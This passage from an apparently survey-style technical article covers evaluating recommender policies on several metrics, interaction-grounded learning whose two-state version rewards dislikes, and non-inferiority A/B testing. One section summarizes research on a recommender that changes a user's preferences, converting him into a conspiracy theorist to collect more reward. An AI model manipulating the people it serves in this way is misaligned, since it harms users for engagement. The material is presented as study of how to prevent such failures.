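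Adding a metric can still prevent a mistaken verdict. Suppose quiet users click on 30% of the pictures that satisfy them, while outspoken users' clicks stay the same. The new policy then lowers the overall click rate by 1.2 points, so it no longer dominates the old one. But each added metric is also another way for two policies to be incomparable.

### How quickly verdicts become rare

An obvious objection to the dominance test is that it decides too few cases. Suppose each of two policies is equally likely to be ahead on any given metric, there are no ties, and the metrics are independent. With k metrics, A is ahead on all of them with probability 1/2ᵏ, and so is B. One of the two therefore dominates with probability

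2/2ᵏ

If each metric were equally likely to favor either of two policies, independently of the others, one policy would always dominate with a single metric. With three metrics, one would dominate in 1 case out of 4, and with ten, in 1 out of 512. With the fifteen reactions that X's feed predicts, it would happen in 1 case out of 16,384.

Real metrics are rarely independent. Dominance is more common if good pictures raise clicks and likes together, and less common if one signal tends to replace another, as on Spotlight. Amigó and colleagues give examples of both patterns. In a 2004 competition to label the roles of words in sentences, nearly every system that substantially improved on one of two metrics also improved on the other. The opposite happened in a competition to sort web pages about people who share a name, where one metric penalises grouping different people's pages together and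 the other penalises splitting one person's pages across groups. One system was ahead on both metrics in only 28 of 153 pairs (18%), compared with the roughly half expected if the metrics were independent.

In that competition, a trivial program that put every page in its own group, without reading any of them, came eighth out of 18 when the two metrics had equal weight and last when the weighting shifted towards keeping each person's pages together. A team can choose weights to compare policies when neither dominates the other, but it may end up preferring a similarly trivial policy.

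### Agreeing on bounds for the weights

As a middle ground between exact weights and none, a team can agree on a range for each weight and judge one policy better only if it scores higher for every combination of weights in those ranges. This is easy to check for a weighted sum, because the difference between two policies' scores is largest and smallest when each weight is at one end of its range.

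Policy D from the earlier table gets 10 more clicks, 4 more likes and 3 more dislikes than the baseline per thousand showings. Count a like as 1 point, a click as c points and a dislike as −d points. D's lead over the baseline is then

10c + 4 − 3d

If the team agrees that a click is worth between 0 and half a like, D's lead is at most 9 − 3d, where d is the number of likes needed to offset one dislike. If it also agrees that a dislike outweighs 3 likes, the baseline is better under every weighting the team considers reasonable. Neither policy dominates the other under the ordinary definition, but the team can still reject D without agreeing on an exact weight for dislikes.

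The same method can be used to evaluate some mixed changes in the emission-rate model. In the earlier example, the new policy improved reward only if the emission rate for dislikes was more than 7/6 of the rate for likes. If an analyst is confident that dissatisfied users press dislike no more readily than satisfied users press like, the analyst can conclude, without knowing either rate, that reward fell.

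Bounds would also strengthen the case against IGL-P(2). At the invented base rates, it could outscore the production baseline only if a click counted for more than two likes. A team that rules out that weighting can reject IGL-P(2) without claiming that the baseline dominates it.

A team should choose the ranges, like the metrics, before it sees the results. Bounds are still valid only if the same weights apply to both policies, so they don't solve the problem of outspoken and quiet users.

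### Counting the cases in which all metrics agree

Amigó and colleagues propose a different kind of help for teams that already use a weighted score. Their Unanimous Improvement Ratio, or UIR, compares two systems separately on each test case:

UIR(A, B) = (cases where A is at least as good on every metric − cases where B is) / all cases

The UIR runs from −1 to 1. In the worked example, A is at least as good as B on both metrics in 6 of 10 cases, and B is at least as good as A on both in 4, so the UIR is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. Both counts include two ties and leave out two cases where each system is better on one metric.

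The UIR reflects whether the metrics agree, which the weighted score does not. For the 28 pairs in the web-page competition where one system was ahead on both metrics, the average gap in the equally weighted score was 0.12. For the other 125 pairs it was 0.13, so a large gap did not indicate that the metrics agreed. The UIR, however, averaged 0.53 in the first group and 0.14 in the second. Significance tests gave a similar result. In 89 pairs, one metric improved significantly while the other got significantly worse. The average gap in the weighted score was larger for these pairs than for the 53 in which at least one metric improved significantly and neither got significantly worse.

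They also report that differences with a high UIR were much more likely to reappear on another test dataset. This would be useful for a recommender whose audience keeps changing, although evidence from sorting web pages may not apply to recommendation.

A recommender team could treat each country, age group or device type as a test case. If it could separate outspoken users from quiet ones and treated each group as a case, the new policy would win one and lose the other, so the UIR would be 0 even though the overall averages show dominance. However, each case would need enough impressions to measure its dislikes, which are already scarce for the service as a whole.

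The UIR also ignores the size of each difference, so a case with 1% more likes counts as much as one with 50% more. It cannot produce a full ranking, because A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C. Amigó and colleagues intend it as a supplement to a weighted score. *An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification* (2020) uses it to assess metrics, by checking how closely differences in one metric follow unanimous improvements across a wider set. A team could use the same check to decide which metric to put at the top of its dashboard.

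### Keeping several policies

If no policy dominates all the others, a team can postpone choosing one by keeping every policy that no other policy dominates. Researchers do this in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to optimize for several goals at once.

In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) criticise the usual practice of combining goals into one reward by hand. An engineer picks weights, trains the system, looks at what it does and adjusts the weights until the result seems acceptable. This tests only a few of the possible weightings, and doubling the weight on a goal needn't double how much of it the system achieves. Engineers also make choices that other people should make, and they have to train the system again if preferences change. Hayes and colleagues would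 prefer decision-makers to see the available trade-offs before choosing.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a case in which the weights on the goals become known only after training. The learner must therefore produce a "coverage set", which contains at least one best policy for every possible set of weights. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) extends the definition to other formulas for combining goals and notes that the smallest coverage set is hard to find.

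If reward is a weighted sum, some policies can be ruled out even though no other single policy dominates them. Suppose policy P gets 30 likes and 6 dislikes per thousand showings, Q gets 20 and 2, and R gets 24 and 4.5. None of them dominates another. But a recommender that uses P for a random 40% of showings and Q for the rest gets 24 likes and 3.6 dislikes, which dominates R. So no weighted sum makes R the best of the three. Since policies can be random, a team should check such mixtures before it keeps a policy on its shortlist.

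Even so, the shortlist can be long, and someone still has to choose a policy from it. If a team compares 100 policies on independent metrics, on average about 5 will be undominated with two metrics and about 14 with three.

Different users may need different policies, which is one reason to keep several non-dominated ones. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that learn from people's choices between pairs of behaviours, where the people belong to groups with different tastes and the system doesn't know who belongs to which. A single average reward may suit no group well or may neglect a small one. The paper treats every recorded choice as a separate goal and proves that, if the data contain no noise, the best policy for each group is Pareto-optimal across all the choices.

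The method searches for a varied set of such policies. It puts the recorded choices in random order and goes through them one at a time, keeping only the candidate policies that agree with each choice. If no remaining candidate agrees with a choice, the method skips it. Because the order changes with each run, a minority's choices sometimes come first, and a candidate that suits the minority survives.

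In a recommender, this could preserve a policy that suits quiet users even if it earned fewer likes overall. Doing so would still require some record of what quiet users prefer, and they leave very little of one because their emission rate is 5%. Real feedback is also noisy, so the proof doesn't cover it.

### Requiring every candidate reward function to agree

So far we have assumed that the weights are unknown but fixed. But a recommender can change what its users want, so the same person would judge its choices differently before and after using it.

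Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate this with Bob, who doesn't want a system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows them anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Bob gives the first one a reward of −100, but once converted he gives each further one +100. A system that adds up his reactions as they occur will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time work much like this, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

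A dominance test on recorded feedback could also favor a policy that changes what users like. If a new policy turned many people into conspiracy theorists, likes could rise and dislikes could fall, and it would dominate the old policy even though all of those people would have objected beforehand. The Spotlight evaluation couldn't detect such a change, because each user appears in it only once.

Carroll and colleagues propose that a policy should be at least as good as inaction according to every reward function the person might come to have. If θ stands for one of these reward functions and EU_θ(π) for the total reward that θ is expected to give policy π, the condition is

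EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ

They call such a policy unambiguously desirable. Among the policies that pass, they choose one that no other passing policy dominates. This second dominance test compares rewards under each θ instead of recorded metrics. They compare this rule with seven other objectives and find that each of those can select a policy that some version of the person considers worse than inaction.

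The proof at the start of this section shows that a policy dominating the baseline is at least as good as the baseline under every non-negative weighting of the metrics. Carroll and colleagues use a similar rule, but they require unanimity among the reward functions a person might actually have, and they compare the policy with inaction instead of with the policy already in use. Their rule would protect Bob because his original self has a veto, whereas a test based on current likes and dislikes gives that self no say once he has changed.

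It is also much harder to apply. Carroll and colleagues assume that we know the possible reward functions and how the system changes them, but a recommender's operator would have to learn both from the same ambiguous feedback. They acknowledge that inaction can also be hard to define. For a social feed, it might mean showing posts in chronological order, showing them at random or showing nothing, and a policy could pass against one of these and fail against another. An operator could compare against the production baseline instead, but then a new policy would pass even if it did as much harm as the old one.

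The rule can also reject everything except inaction, as it does for Bob, whose two selves disagree completely about conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their rule very conservative. They suggest that designers may need to reconsider whether to build a system at all if it has no action that every version of a person would accept.

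## Simulations with a known reward: why a learner collected dislikes

In a simulation, researchers decide in advance which items satisfy which users, so they can check the latent reward directly. Maghakian and colleagues used simulations to explain why IGL-P(2) collects dislikes, and traced the problem to how the algorithm converts feedback into reward.

### Why the learner needs assumptions

A recommender can't infer satisfaction from feedback alone. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples. In the first, the feedback only repeats who the user was and which item she saw, which the system already knew. Different sets of tastes can then produce the same records, so any algorithm that succeeds for one set must fail for another.

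The second example compares two mirror-image worlds. In the first, Dana presses one button when a picture satisfies her and another when it doesn't. In the second, her satisfaction with every picture is reversed, and so is her use of the buttons. Both worlds produce the same logs, but the best policy in one is the worst in the other.

*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the problem, breaks the tie by assuming that random choices usually fail. Its method looks for a policy and an interpretation of the feedback that together differ as much as possible from random choice. The two candidates are the best policy with the correct interpretation and the worst policy with the interpretation reversed. If random choices earn little reward, the worst policy can't do much worse than random, so the best policy differs from random by more. The method doesn't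 work with only two options, because random choice then does too well.

The three versions of interaction-grounded learning also differ in what they let the feedback depend on. In the 2021 version, equally satisfied users all respond in the same way to every item. The 2022 version lets the response vary with the item but not with the user. IGL-P lets it vary with the user, but assumes that the feedback y is independent of the item a given the user x and her reward r (y ⟂ a | x, r).

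### Predicting the picture from the reaction

IGL-P uses a technique called inverse kinematics to predict from the user and her feedback which item the system showed. The shown item is already on record, so the prediction is useful only as a measure of how strongly the feedback depends on the item. Under the assumption above, that dependence can come only from the reward.

Maghakian and colleagues derive this formula for the prediction:

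P(a | y, x) = Σᵣ P(r | y, x) × [P(r | a, x) P(a | x) / Σₐ′ P(r | a′, x) P(a′ | x)]

For each reward state, we multiply the probability that Dana was in that state, given her feedback, by item a's share of her time in that state. We then add up the results.

The derivation starts from Bayes' rule, P(a | y, x) = P(a | x) P(y | a, x) / P(y | x), and splits P(y | a, x) by reward state r. The independence assumption then removes the item a from P(y | r, a, x), and applying Bayes' rule again gives the formula.

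The first factor describes what the feedback means and the second describes which items produce which rewards. Knowing the left-hand side isn't enough to separate them, because we could swap the labels of the reward states, or make one factor larger and the other smaller, without changing the result. Maghakian and colleagues therefore add two assumptions:

- Non-neutral rewards are rare. If the system picked items at random, Dana would be indifferent more than half the time.
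- Feedback is perfectly decodable, meaning that P(r | y, x) is always 0 or 1.

Now suppose Dana was indifferent. Only the term for r = 0 remains in the sum:

P(a | y, x) = P(r = 0 | a, x) P(a | x) / Σₐ′ P(r = 0 | a′, x) P(a′ | x) ≤ 2P(a | x)

The inequality holds because the numerator is at most P(a | x) and the denominator is more than a half. So if the feedback more than doubles the shown item's probability, Dana can't have been indifferent.

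If ten pictures are equally likely to appear, each has a prior probability of 0.1, so the threshold is 0.2. Suppose the lighthouse with the clickbait caption annoys Dana on 60% of showings, four other pictures annoy her on 10% each, and the remaining five never do. The lighthouse then accounts for 0.6 / (0.6 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.6 of her annoyance. When Dana presses dislike after seeing the lighthouse, its predicted probability is therefore 0.6, three times the threshold, so the algorithm treats the reaction as non-neutral.

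This calculation doesn't depend on how often Dana presses the dislike button when a picture annoys her. If she pressed it for one annoying picture in fifty instead of one in five, the lighthouse would still account for 60% of her dislikes, but the algorithm would need to show her more pictures to learn that figure.

The rule works in only one direction. A dislike for one of the four mildly annoying pictures gives that picture a probability of 0.1, which is below the threshold, so the algorithm records it as neutral even though Dana was annoyed.

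A rare signal can also be neutral. If Dana hit dislike by accident once in a thousand showings, regardless of the picture, those dislikes would leave every picture's probability at 0.1. AIhub's shorter account describes the method as looking for rarely observed signals, but the conference paper more carefully requires that the signal's probability depend strongly on the item.

### How two states turn a dislike into a success

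The algorithm can use the threshold to detect that Dana wasn't indifferent, but not whether she was pleased or annoyed. IGL-P(2) has only two states, so it labels any non-neutral reaction as satisfied. It records a reward of 1 for the lighthouse, and the contextual bandit it trains learns to show the lighthouse more often. Dana then presses dislike more often, and IGL-P(2) records another reward of 1 for each dislike over the threshold.

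AIhub illustrates the error with a dog, Lassie, who shakes with fear when a neighbour runs a lawnmower. A two-state learner would treat the rare shaking as a good sign and act to produce more of it.

The error does not correct itself, because Maghakian and colleagues use importance weighting to make the data look as though the system had picked at random. The derivation needs non-neutral rewards to be rare, and once a policy is any good, such rewards are no longer rare under it. Suppose the bandit comes to show the lighthouse half the time. Without the weighting, the lighthouse's prior would be 0.5, and dislikes would stop earning a reward because no probability can exceed twice that prior. The weighting gives each showing of the lighthouse a weight of 0.2 and each showing of another picture a weight of 1.8. This returns the lighthouse's prior to 0.1 and its probability after a dislike to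 0.6, so IGL-P(2) keeps recording successes.

### The "definitely negative" signal

The designers mark negative feedback for IGL-P(3) with a function, DN, which equals −1 for the marked feedback and 0 for everything else. Satisfied users must never give the marked feedback, and dissatisfied users must give it at least some of the time. The inferred reward is then

- 0 if P(a | y, x) ≤ 2P(a | x)
- −1/α if P(a | y, x) > 2P(a | x) and DN = −1
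- 1 otherwise

Here α is the share of dissatisfied reactions that carry the mark. Maghakian and colleagues treat it as a setting to tune. If dissatisfied users press dislike 20% of the time and skip the picture otherwise, α should be 0.2, and each dislike counts as −5. The table shows what each learner records when the reaction passes the threshold. The no-feedback row assumes that indifferent users give no feedback.

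| Reaction | True reward | IGL-P(2) records | IGL-P(3) records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click or like | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dislike | −1 | 1 | −5 |
| Skip | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula gives the skip in the last row a reward of 1, even when Dana is annoyed, because a skip has no mark. The large penalty for dislikes compensates for this. Of every five showings that annoy Dana, one earns −5 and four earn 1 each, for a total of −1, or −0.2 per showing. The bandit therefore learns to avoid the picture.

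This depends on setting α low enough. If dissatisfied users press dislike only 10% of the time and α is still 0.2, the rewards for ten annoying showings are −5 once and +1 nine times, which total +4. IGL-P(3) then makes the same error as IGL-P(2).

Even when α matches the dislike rate, the formula understates annoyance, since it gives an average of −0.2 for a true reward of −1. Suppose a picture annoys Dana on 60 showings out of 100, satisfies her on 20 and leaves her indifferent on 20, and all her non-neutral reactions pass the threshold. Her 12 dislikes contribute −60, her 48 skips contribute 48 and her 20 satisfied reactions contribute 20. The total is +8, so the bandit ranks this picture above one that she ignores completely, although the true total is −40. Setting α to 1/9 would raise the penalty per dislike from 5 to 9 and give the correct total.

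### The workshop simulations

Maghakian and colleagues' simulated users can give five signals: like, dislike, click, skip and none. Before each run, the simulator fixes each user's reward for every item and the probability of each signal in each reward state. To keep the results easy to interpret, the researchers also made the feedback perfectly decodable, although they say the feedback in their production data is not.

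In the two-state version, users click or like when satisfied and otherwise dislike, skip or do nothing, and IGL-P(2) improves steadily. The three-state version separates dissatisfied users, who dislike or skip, from indifferent ones. IGL-P(2) then alternates between maximising satisfaction and maximising dissatisfaction, and average satisfaction is much lower. (The workshop text at one point mistakenly attributes this to IGL-P(3), which the conference appendix corrects.) The researchers don't explain why it keeps switching. IGL-P(2) assigns a reward of 1 both to a picture that delights a user and to one that annoys her, so small chance differences between the estimates may be enough to make the policy switch.

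IGL-P(3) converges quickly in the same simulator and never optimises for dissatisfaction, even though dissatisfied users dislike only 20% of the time and skip the other 80%. Maghakian and colleagues then varied the dislike rate, averaging ten runs at each value. Lower rates slowed learning, but final performance was strong at every rate tested. Neither paper's text gives the value of α in these runs. By the arithmetic above, Maghakian and colleagues must have either lowered α with the dislike rate or chosen a value low enough for all the rates.

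Each simulated user's reward for an item is fixed, so a picture can't please her on one showing and annoy her on the next. The simulator therefore couldn't reveal the problem with mixed pictures.

The simulated dislike rate of 20% of annoying videos is also probably much higher than the real one. In VK's video logs, about 0.03% of showings drew a dislike. At a 20% rate, that would mean only about 0.15% of showings annoyed anyone, which is hard to believe. A real learner would therefore probably need more data than the simulated one.

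These runs show that a two-state learner can collect dislikes with no error in its data and no accidental feedback. They are weaker evidence that this happened on Spotlight. Maghakian and colleagues first noticed a two-state learner maximising clearly negative feedback in their production data and designed the simulator with production observations in mind, so its agreement with production is not independent confirmation. CB-Click, which doesn't infer rewards, also increased dislikes on Spotlight by about a third, nearly as much as IGL-P(2), so a learner can collect dislikes in other ways, such as by optimising for clicks.

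### Users who mean opposite things

The conference paper adds a simulation to test the assumption that each user has her own way of expressing satisfaction. It uses Covertype, a public dataset for predicting forest type from map data. The learner picks a forest type, and the latent reward is 1 if the choice is right and 0 if it is wrong. The learner receives only one of 100 words from one of 100 simulated users. Half the users say "good" words when the answer is right and "bad" words when it is wrong, and the other half do the opposite.

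Every word would be useless to a learner that assumed all users shared a language, because half the users use each word to mean "right" and the other half use it to mean "wrong". IGL-P separated both the words and the users cleanly into two groups without labels. But the simulation has only two reward states, and neither represents a user who is worse off than an indifferent one, so we can't use it to learn anything about dislikes.

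### Simulated Facebook readers

Another simulation starts from real data, all the posts from the Facebook pages of ABC News, CBS News, CNN, Fox News and The New York Times between May and November 2016. The data include each post's text and its total numbers of comments, shares and reactions (like, love, haha, wow, sad and angry).

Maghakian and colleagues compare IGL-P(3) with two contextual bandits based on rewards that Facebook had used. CB-emoji maximises reactions other than likes, because Facebook once valued an emoji reaction at five likes. CB-comment maximises comments, which Facebook later promoted to encourage "meaningful social interactions". IGL-P(3) treats the angry reaction as definitely negative. Each learner chooses posts for five groups of readers, one per outlet.

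Nobody recorded whether the original readers were satisfied, so the researchers approximated the reward. They classified each group's experience of a post as positive, neutral or negative, using the post's reaction totals and a numerical description of the outlet. The simulator draws each reader's feedback from a fixed distribution that depends on her group and this approximate reward.

CB-comment reduced dissatisfaction among CBS readers but raised it in three of the five groups, the readers of ABC, Fox and The New York Times. CB-emoji maximised dissatisfaction among CBS and CNN readers because they use many of the emoji to express dissatisfaction. Only IGL-P(3) consistently showed posts that readers in every group enjoyed.

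CB-comment and CB-emoji both made users unhappy even though neither used a two-state model. Each had a fixed reward for a signal that could mean approval in one group and disapproval in another, so a policy could earn more reward by making one group less happy. This is a more severe version of the problem with outspoken and quiet users, who differed only in how often they pressed like.

AIhub describes the Facebook test as one of "two real-world recommendation scenarios" in which IGL-P succeeds. The posts and their reaction totals are real, but the readers and their satisfaction are simulated. The simulation derives the reward partly from the reactions, then uses that reward to generate the reactions that the learners receive. If a satisfied reader presses angry because a story about an injustice has moved her, the angry reaction isn't definitely negative, and IGL-P(3) would avoid news stories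 that its readers value. This would count as a success in the simulation if such stories had been classified as negative experiences.

### Replacing the step with a ramp

*Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) gives the proof that IGL-P lacks, but only for a modified version with two reward states. It also identifies a weakness in the original rule, which gives a reward of 0 below the threshold and 1 above it. The algorithm has to estimate the probability of the shown item from limited data, so if the true value is close to the threshold, a tiny error can change the reward from 1 to 0.

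The new version assumes known limits on how common satisfaction is. For each user, the probabilities that the K items satisfy her add up to at most B, where B < K/2, and the best item satisfies her with probability at least θ. The threshold is then θ/B instead of twice the prior.

With this threshold and perfect estimates, the rule never overstates the reward, and it infers the best item's reward exactly. Suppose the lighthouse satisfies Dana on 60% of showings and the waterfall on 10%, and the probabilities for all ten pictures add up to 1. If B = 1 and θ = 0.6, the threshold is 0.6. A like for the lighthouse gives it a probability of 0.6, which meets the threshold, so the inferred reward is 1. A like for the waterfall gives it a probability of 0.1, so the inferred reward is 0. The rule therefore understates the waterfall's reward, but this does no harm because the policy with the highest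 inferred reward still has the highest true reward.

The lighthouse's true probability is exactly at the threshold of 0.6, so if the algorithm estimates it as 0.59, the step rule wrongly gives it a reward of 0. The paper replaces the step with a ramp. When Dana is not satisfied, the shown picture's probability can't exceed 1/(K − B), or 0.11 here. The reward rises in a straight line from 0 at about 0.36, halfway between 0.11 and the threshold, to 1 at 0.6. An estimate of 0.59 gives a reward of about 0.96, so a small error in the estimate causes only a small error in the reward.

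The proof bounds regret, the total reward lost by not using the best policy from the start. Over T showings, regret grows no faster than about T^(2/3), so the average loss per showing shrinks at least as fast as 1/T^(1/3). Eight times as many showings halve the bound on average loss.

The paper tests both rules on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The learner sees a digit and guesses what it is. If the guess is right, the feedback is an image of the next digit up; if it is wrong, the next digit down. An image of a 6 means "right" after a 5 and "wrong" after a 7. After 60,000 rounds, the better of two algorithms identified 90.3% of new digits with the ramp and 89.4% with the step. The other identified 75.9% and 72.6%.

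The paper calls this improvement a clear margin, but each figure averages only four runs. For the better algorithm, the standard deviation between runs was about 4 percentage points, several times the difference between the two rules. The experiment shows that the method can learn without seeing a reward, but it gives only weak evidence that the ramp helps.

A second experiment uses text as feedback. For each of 20,000 questions, a large language model wrote one good answer and a much smaller model wrote four bad ones. The large model also wrote the user's reply to each answer, either satisfied or unsatisfied. Using only these replies, the learner got better at picking the good answer, and its inferred reward stayed below the true reward, as the theory predicts. But the same model wrote the good answers and the users' replies, and real users may be less consistent.

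Neither the proof nor the experiments cover dissatisfaction as a separate state. With only two states, a dislike that singles out the lighthouse would still earn a reward under the ramp, so the ramp doesn't prevent the failure of IGL-P(2).

### Feedback at the end of a conversation

*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to interactions with several steps, such as a conversation in which an assistant asks questions before it makes a booking. The user reacts only at the end. The reward is again 0 or 1 and depends only on the final situation and action. The feedback may depend on the user, the final situation and the reward, but not on the steps that led to that situation.

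The algorithm first learns how to reach each possible final situation and ignores those it can rarely reach. It then tries random final actions in the remaining situations and learns to predict each action from the feedback. Finally, it converts the predictions into rewards with a version of the ramp.

This method fails when every action has the same chance of success. For example, if a conversation has gone so badly that any reply will disappoint the user, her reaction doesn't help predict which reply she received. Zhang and colleagues therefore require the designer to supply the reward for these situations.

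A recommender can reach a similar state in a single step. If all ten pictures annoyed Dana equally, each would have a probability of 0.1 of being the one shown, given a dislike, and IGL-P would infer that she was indifferent. The assumption that non-neutral rewards are rare excludes this case, but an operator could not tell from the inferred rewards that the assumption had failed. The operator could tell from the dislike rate, because it includes every dislike, whether or not the shown picture is easy to predict.

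When the learner must also learn how to reach each situation, the bound on its regret grows as T^(3/4) instead of T^(2/3), so halving the bound on average loss per conversation takes 16 times as many conversations instead of 8.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the algorithm on an artificial task with three steps, each with five possible actions. One action is right at each step and works 90% of the time, so the best possible average reward is 0.9³ = 0.729. The feedback equals the reward in one context, which occurs 70% of the time, and is the opposite of the reward in the other. After 40,000 rounds of policy learning, the average reward was close to 0.7.

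Another simulation combined about 3,700 dialogues about booking restaurants and films. The learner had to choose a clarifying question and then a booking, and a language model supplied the wrong options. The average reward reached 0.95 out of 1.

### No simulation tests the dominance verdict

These simulations could have tested the dominance test, because they have both feedback and a known reward. Researchers could compare two policies on clicks, likes and dislikes, and if one dominates, check whether it also satisfies users more. Maghakian and colleagues' papers and appendices do not report such a comparison, and neither do the 2024 and 2026 studies. All of them report the latent reward, and the later papers also report how closely the inferred reward follows it.

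In the three-state workshop simulator, the dominance test would pass almost automatically. Satisfied users always click or like, so the share of satisfying showings is exactly C + L. If every dissatisfied user presses dislike 20% of the time, the share of dissatisfying showings is 5D. The average reward is therefore

V = C + L − 5D

The reward is a weighted sum that rises with clicks and likes and falls with dislikes, so a dominating policy always has a higher reward, apart from sampling error.

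A more demanding simulation would let dislike rates differ between users. A policy could then reduce dislikes by annoying quiet users instead of outspoken ones, and dominate a policy that annoyed fewer people. Counting skips as a fourth metric would expose this in the workshop simulator, where every dissatisfied user either dislikes or skips. Spotlight has no skip signal, so an annoyed user who doesn't press dislike may look the same there as an indifferent one. The simulation should also include accidental clicks and clickbait.

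Researchers could begin with the Facebook simulation, because its reader groups already express dissatisfaction in different ways and its code is public. They would need to count likes, comments and angry reactions under IGL-P(3), CB-emoji and CB-comment, decide whether more or less of each signal is better, and check whether any policy dominates one that readers enjoyed more. Nobody has published how often one recommender policy dominates another, or how often the dominating policy is worse for users. Repeating the comparison with many pairs of policies would give both figures.

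## Live experiments: deciding on several metrics at once

A live experiment involves real users but, unlike a simulation, can't reveal the latent reward. In the simplest design, an A/B test, the company assigns each user at random to the old policy or the new one and compares the two groups' metrics. Analysts don't need importance weighting, and both groups contain about the same mix of outspoken and quiet users. Randomisation doesn't rule out the surrogate paradox, though, because the new policy can still please outspoken users at the expense of quiet ones.

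### Showing that a policy is no worse

Dominance allows ties, but no finite sample can prove that two rates are equal. The hypothetical policy A had exactly as many dislikes as the baseline, but an experiment would show slightly more dislikes under A about half the time, no matter how many users took part.

The usual remedy is a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest deterioration that a team agrees in advance to treat as no deterioration. Let δ be the true change in a metric, written so that a positive change is good, and let ε be the margin. The analyst runs two kinds of test:

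- A non-inferiority test tries to reject δ ≤ −ε, and so to conclude that any deterioration is smaller than the margin.
- A superiority test tries to reject δ ≤ 0, and so to conclude that the metric improved.

The experiment supports a claim of dominance, up to the margins, if the new policy passes the non-inferiority test on every metric and the superiority test on at least one. With ε = 0 the two tests are identical, so the policy would have to beat the baseline on every metric. Policy A, which ties the baseline on dislikes, would pass a 5%-level test on that metric only 5% of the time, and a larger experiment wouldn't help.

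Spotify uses a rule of nearly this form. In *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) divide metrics into success metrics, which a change should improve, and guardrail metrics, which it must not harm by more than a margin. In their example, a team wants people to play more minutes of music and uses podcast minutes as a guardrail, in case the extra music replaces podcasts. The basic rule is to launch if at least one success metric is significantly better and every guardrail is significantly non-inferior. A recommender team could turn this into a dominance test by using clicks, likes and dislikes each as both a success metric and a guardrail.

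Passing a non-inferiority test is harder than finding no significant deterioration. In *Introduction and Motivation*, Kohavi, Tang and Xu describe a Bing experiment in which revenue rose dramatically while user-experience metrics "did not significantly degrade". The same could be true of an experiment too small to detect a real decline. On Spotlight, IGL-P(3) would have failed a non-inferiority test on dislikes with a 10% margin, because its interval included increases of up to 27.4%.

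### Which error rates need correcting

A team can mistakenly launch a policy that doesn't meet the standard (a type I error) or reject one that does (a type II error). The significance level α limits the probability of a type I error. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real effect of a specified size, so a test with 80% power has a type II error rate β of 20%.

Suppose a new policy changes nothing and the team tests three independent metrics for superiority, each at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, because the policy has three chances to look better by luck. The team can reduce this to 5% or less by testing each metric at 5%/3.

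The non-inferiority tests don't need this correction, because a policy must pass all of them to launch. If the new policy increases dislikes by more than the margin, it has at most a 5% chance of passing the dislike test, and it must still pass the others. Adding tests therefore can't make a wrongful launch more likely. Statisticians call a rule that requires every test to pass an intersection-union test, and a rule that requires only one to pass a union-intersection test.

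However, a good policy must now meet several requirements, and it could fail any of them by chance. Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by dividing the allowed type II error rate, β, among the requirements. With three non-inferiority tests plus the requirement of at least one success, a team that wants 80% power overall should divide its 20% error rate by four, giving 5% each, and design each test for 95% power. Schultzberg and colleagues prove that this works however the metrics are correlated, which matters on a service such as Spotlight, where a like replaces a click.

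They write that, as far as they know, nobody had discussed this power correction in the literature on online experiments, although statisticians already knew of it. If a team corrects only α, dividing 5% by all six tests (three for superiority and three for non-inferiority) without adding users, the power of each non-inferiority test falls from 80% to about 54%. If the tests are independent, a policy that doesn't change those metrics then passes all three only about 15% of the time.

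### How many users a dominance claim needs

Even without that mistake, three independent tests with 80% power all pass only 0.8³ = 51% of the time, so a team that runs them could miss about half of the policies it is looking for. With ten such tests, all pass less than 11% of the time. If the three results always rose and fell together, the chance of all three passing would stay at 80%. In the worst case, it would be 40%.

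Raising each non-inferiority test from 80% to 95% power takes about 75% more data. The rarest metric determines how much data that is. For a rare event, and treating showings as independent, each policy needs roughly

2(z_α + z_β)²/m²

recorded events, where m is the margin as a fraction. The two z values come from the normal distribution and are 1.645 for a 5% significance level and 0.842 for 80% power, so the formula gives about 12.4/m².

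A 5% margin requires nearly 5,000 dislikes per policy. At the rates in VK's video logs, collecting them takes about 17 million showings, while the same test on likes needs only about 170,000 showings. With 95% power, the dislike test needs about 30 million showings, and reducing the margin from 5% to 1% multiplies any of these figures by 25. Showings to the same person aren't really independent, so a real experiment would usually need more.

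Running an experiment for longer doesn't always make its estimates more precise. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that for several of Bing's key metrics, the confidence interval for the percentage change did not shrink as the experiment continued. It also reports that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metrics they were designed to improve. Policies that improve one metric and harm none of the others should be rarer still.

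### A large fall in dislikes and a small fall in viewers

In *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, Wang, Halpern and colleagues (2023) report live experiments on a short-form content platform with billions of users. They don't name the platform, but they work at Google and the description fits YouTube.

The experiment changed the model that picks a few hundred candidate items from a huge catalogue before a second model ranks them. The old version learned only from positive reactions. The new one also learns from each item a user disliked, with a penalty of −log(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of recommending that item. The penalty is about 0.01 when p is 0.01 and 2.3 when p is 0.9, so training lowers the probability of items like those the user disliked. If the penalty instead reused the formula for positive reactions with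 a negative weight, the training updates would grow without limit as p approached zero.

The homepage experiment had these results:

| Metric | Change from baseline |
|---|---|
| Dislike rate | −2.44% |
| Repeated dislikes of the same creator | −9.60% |
| Users who dismissed an item | −2.05% |
| Viewers | −0.14% |

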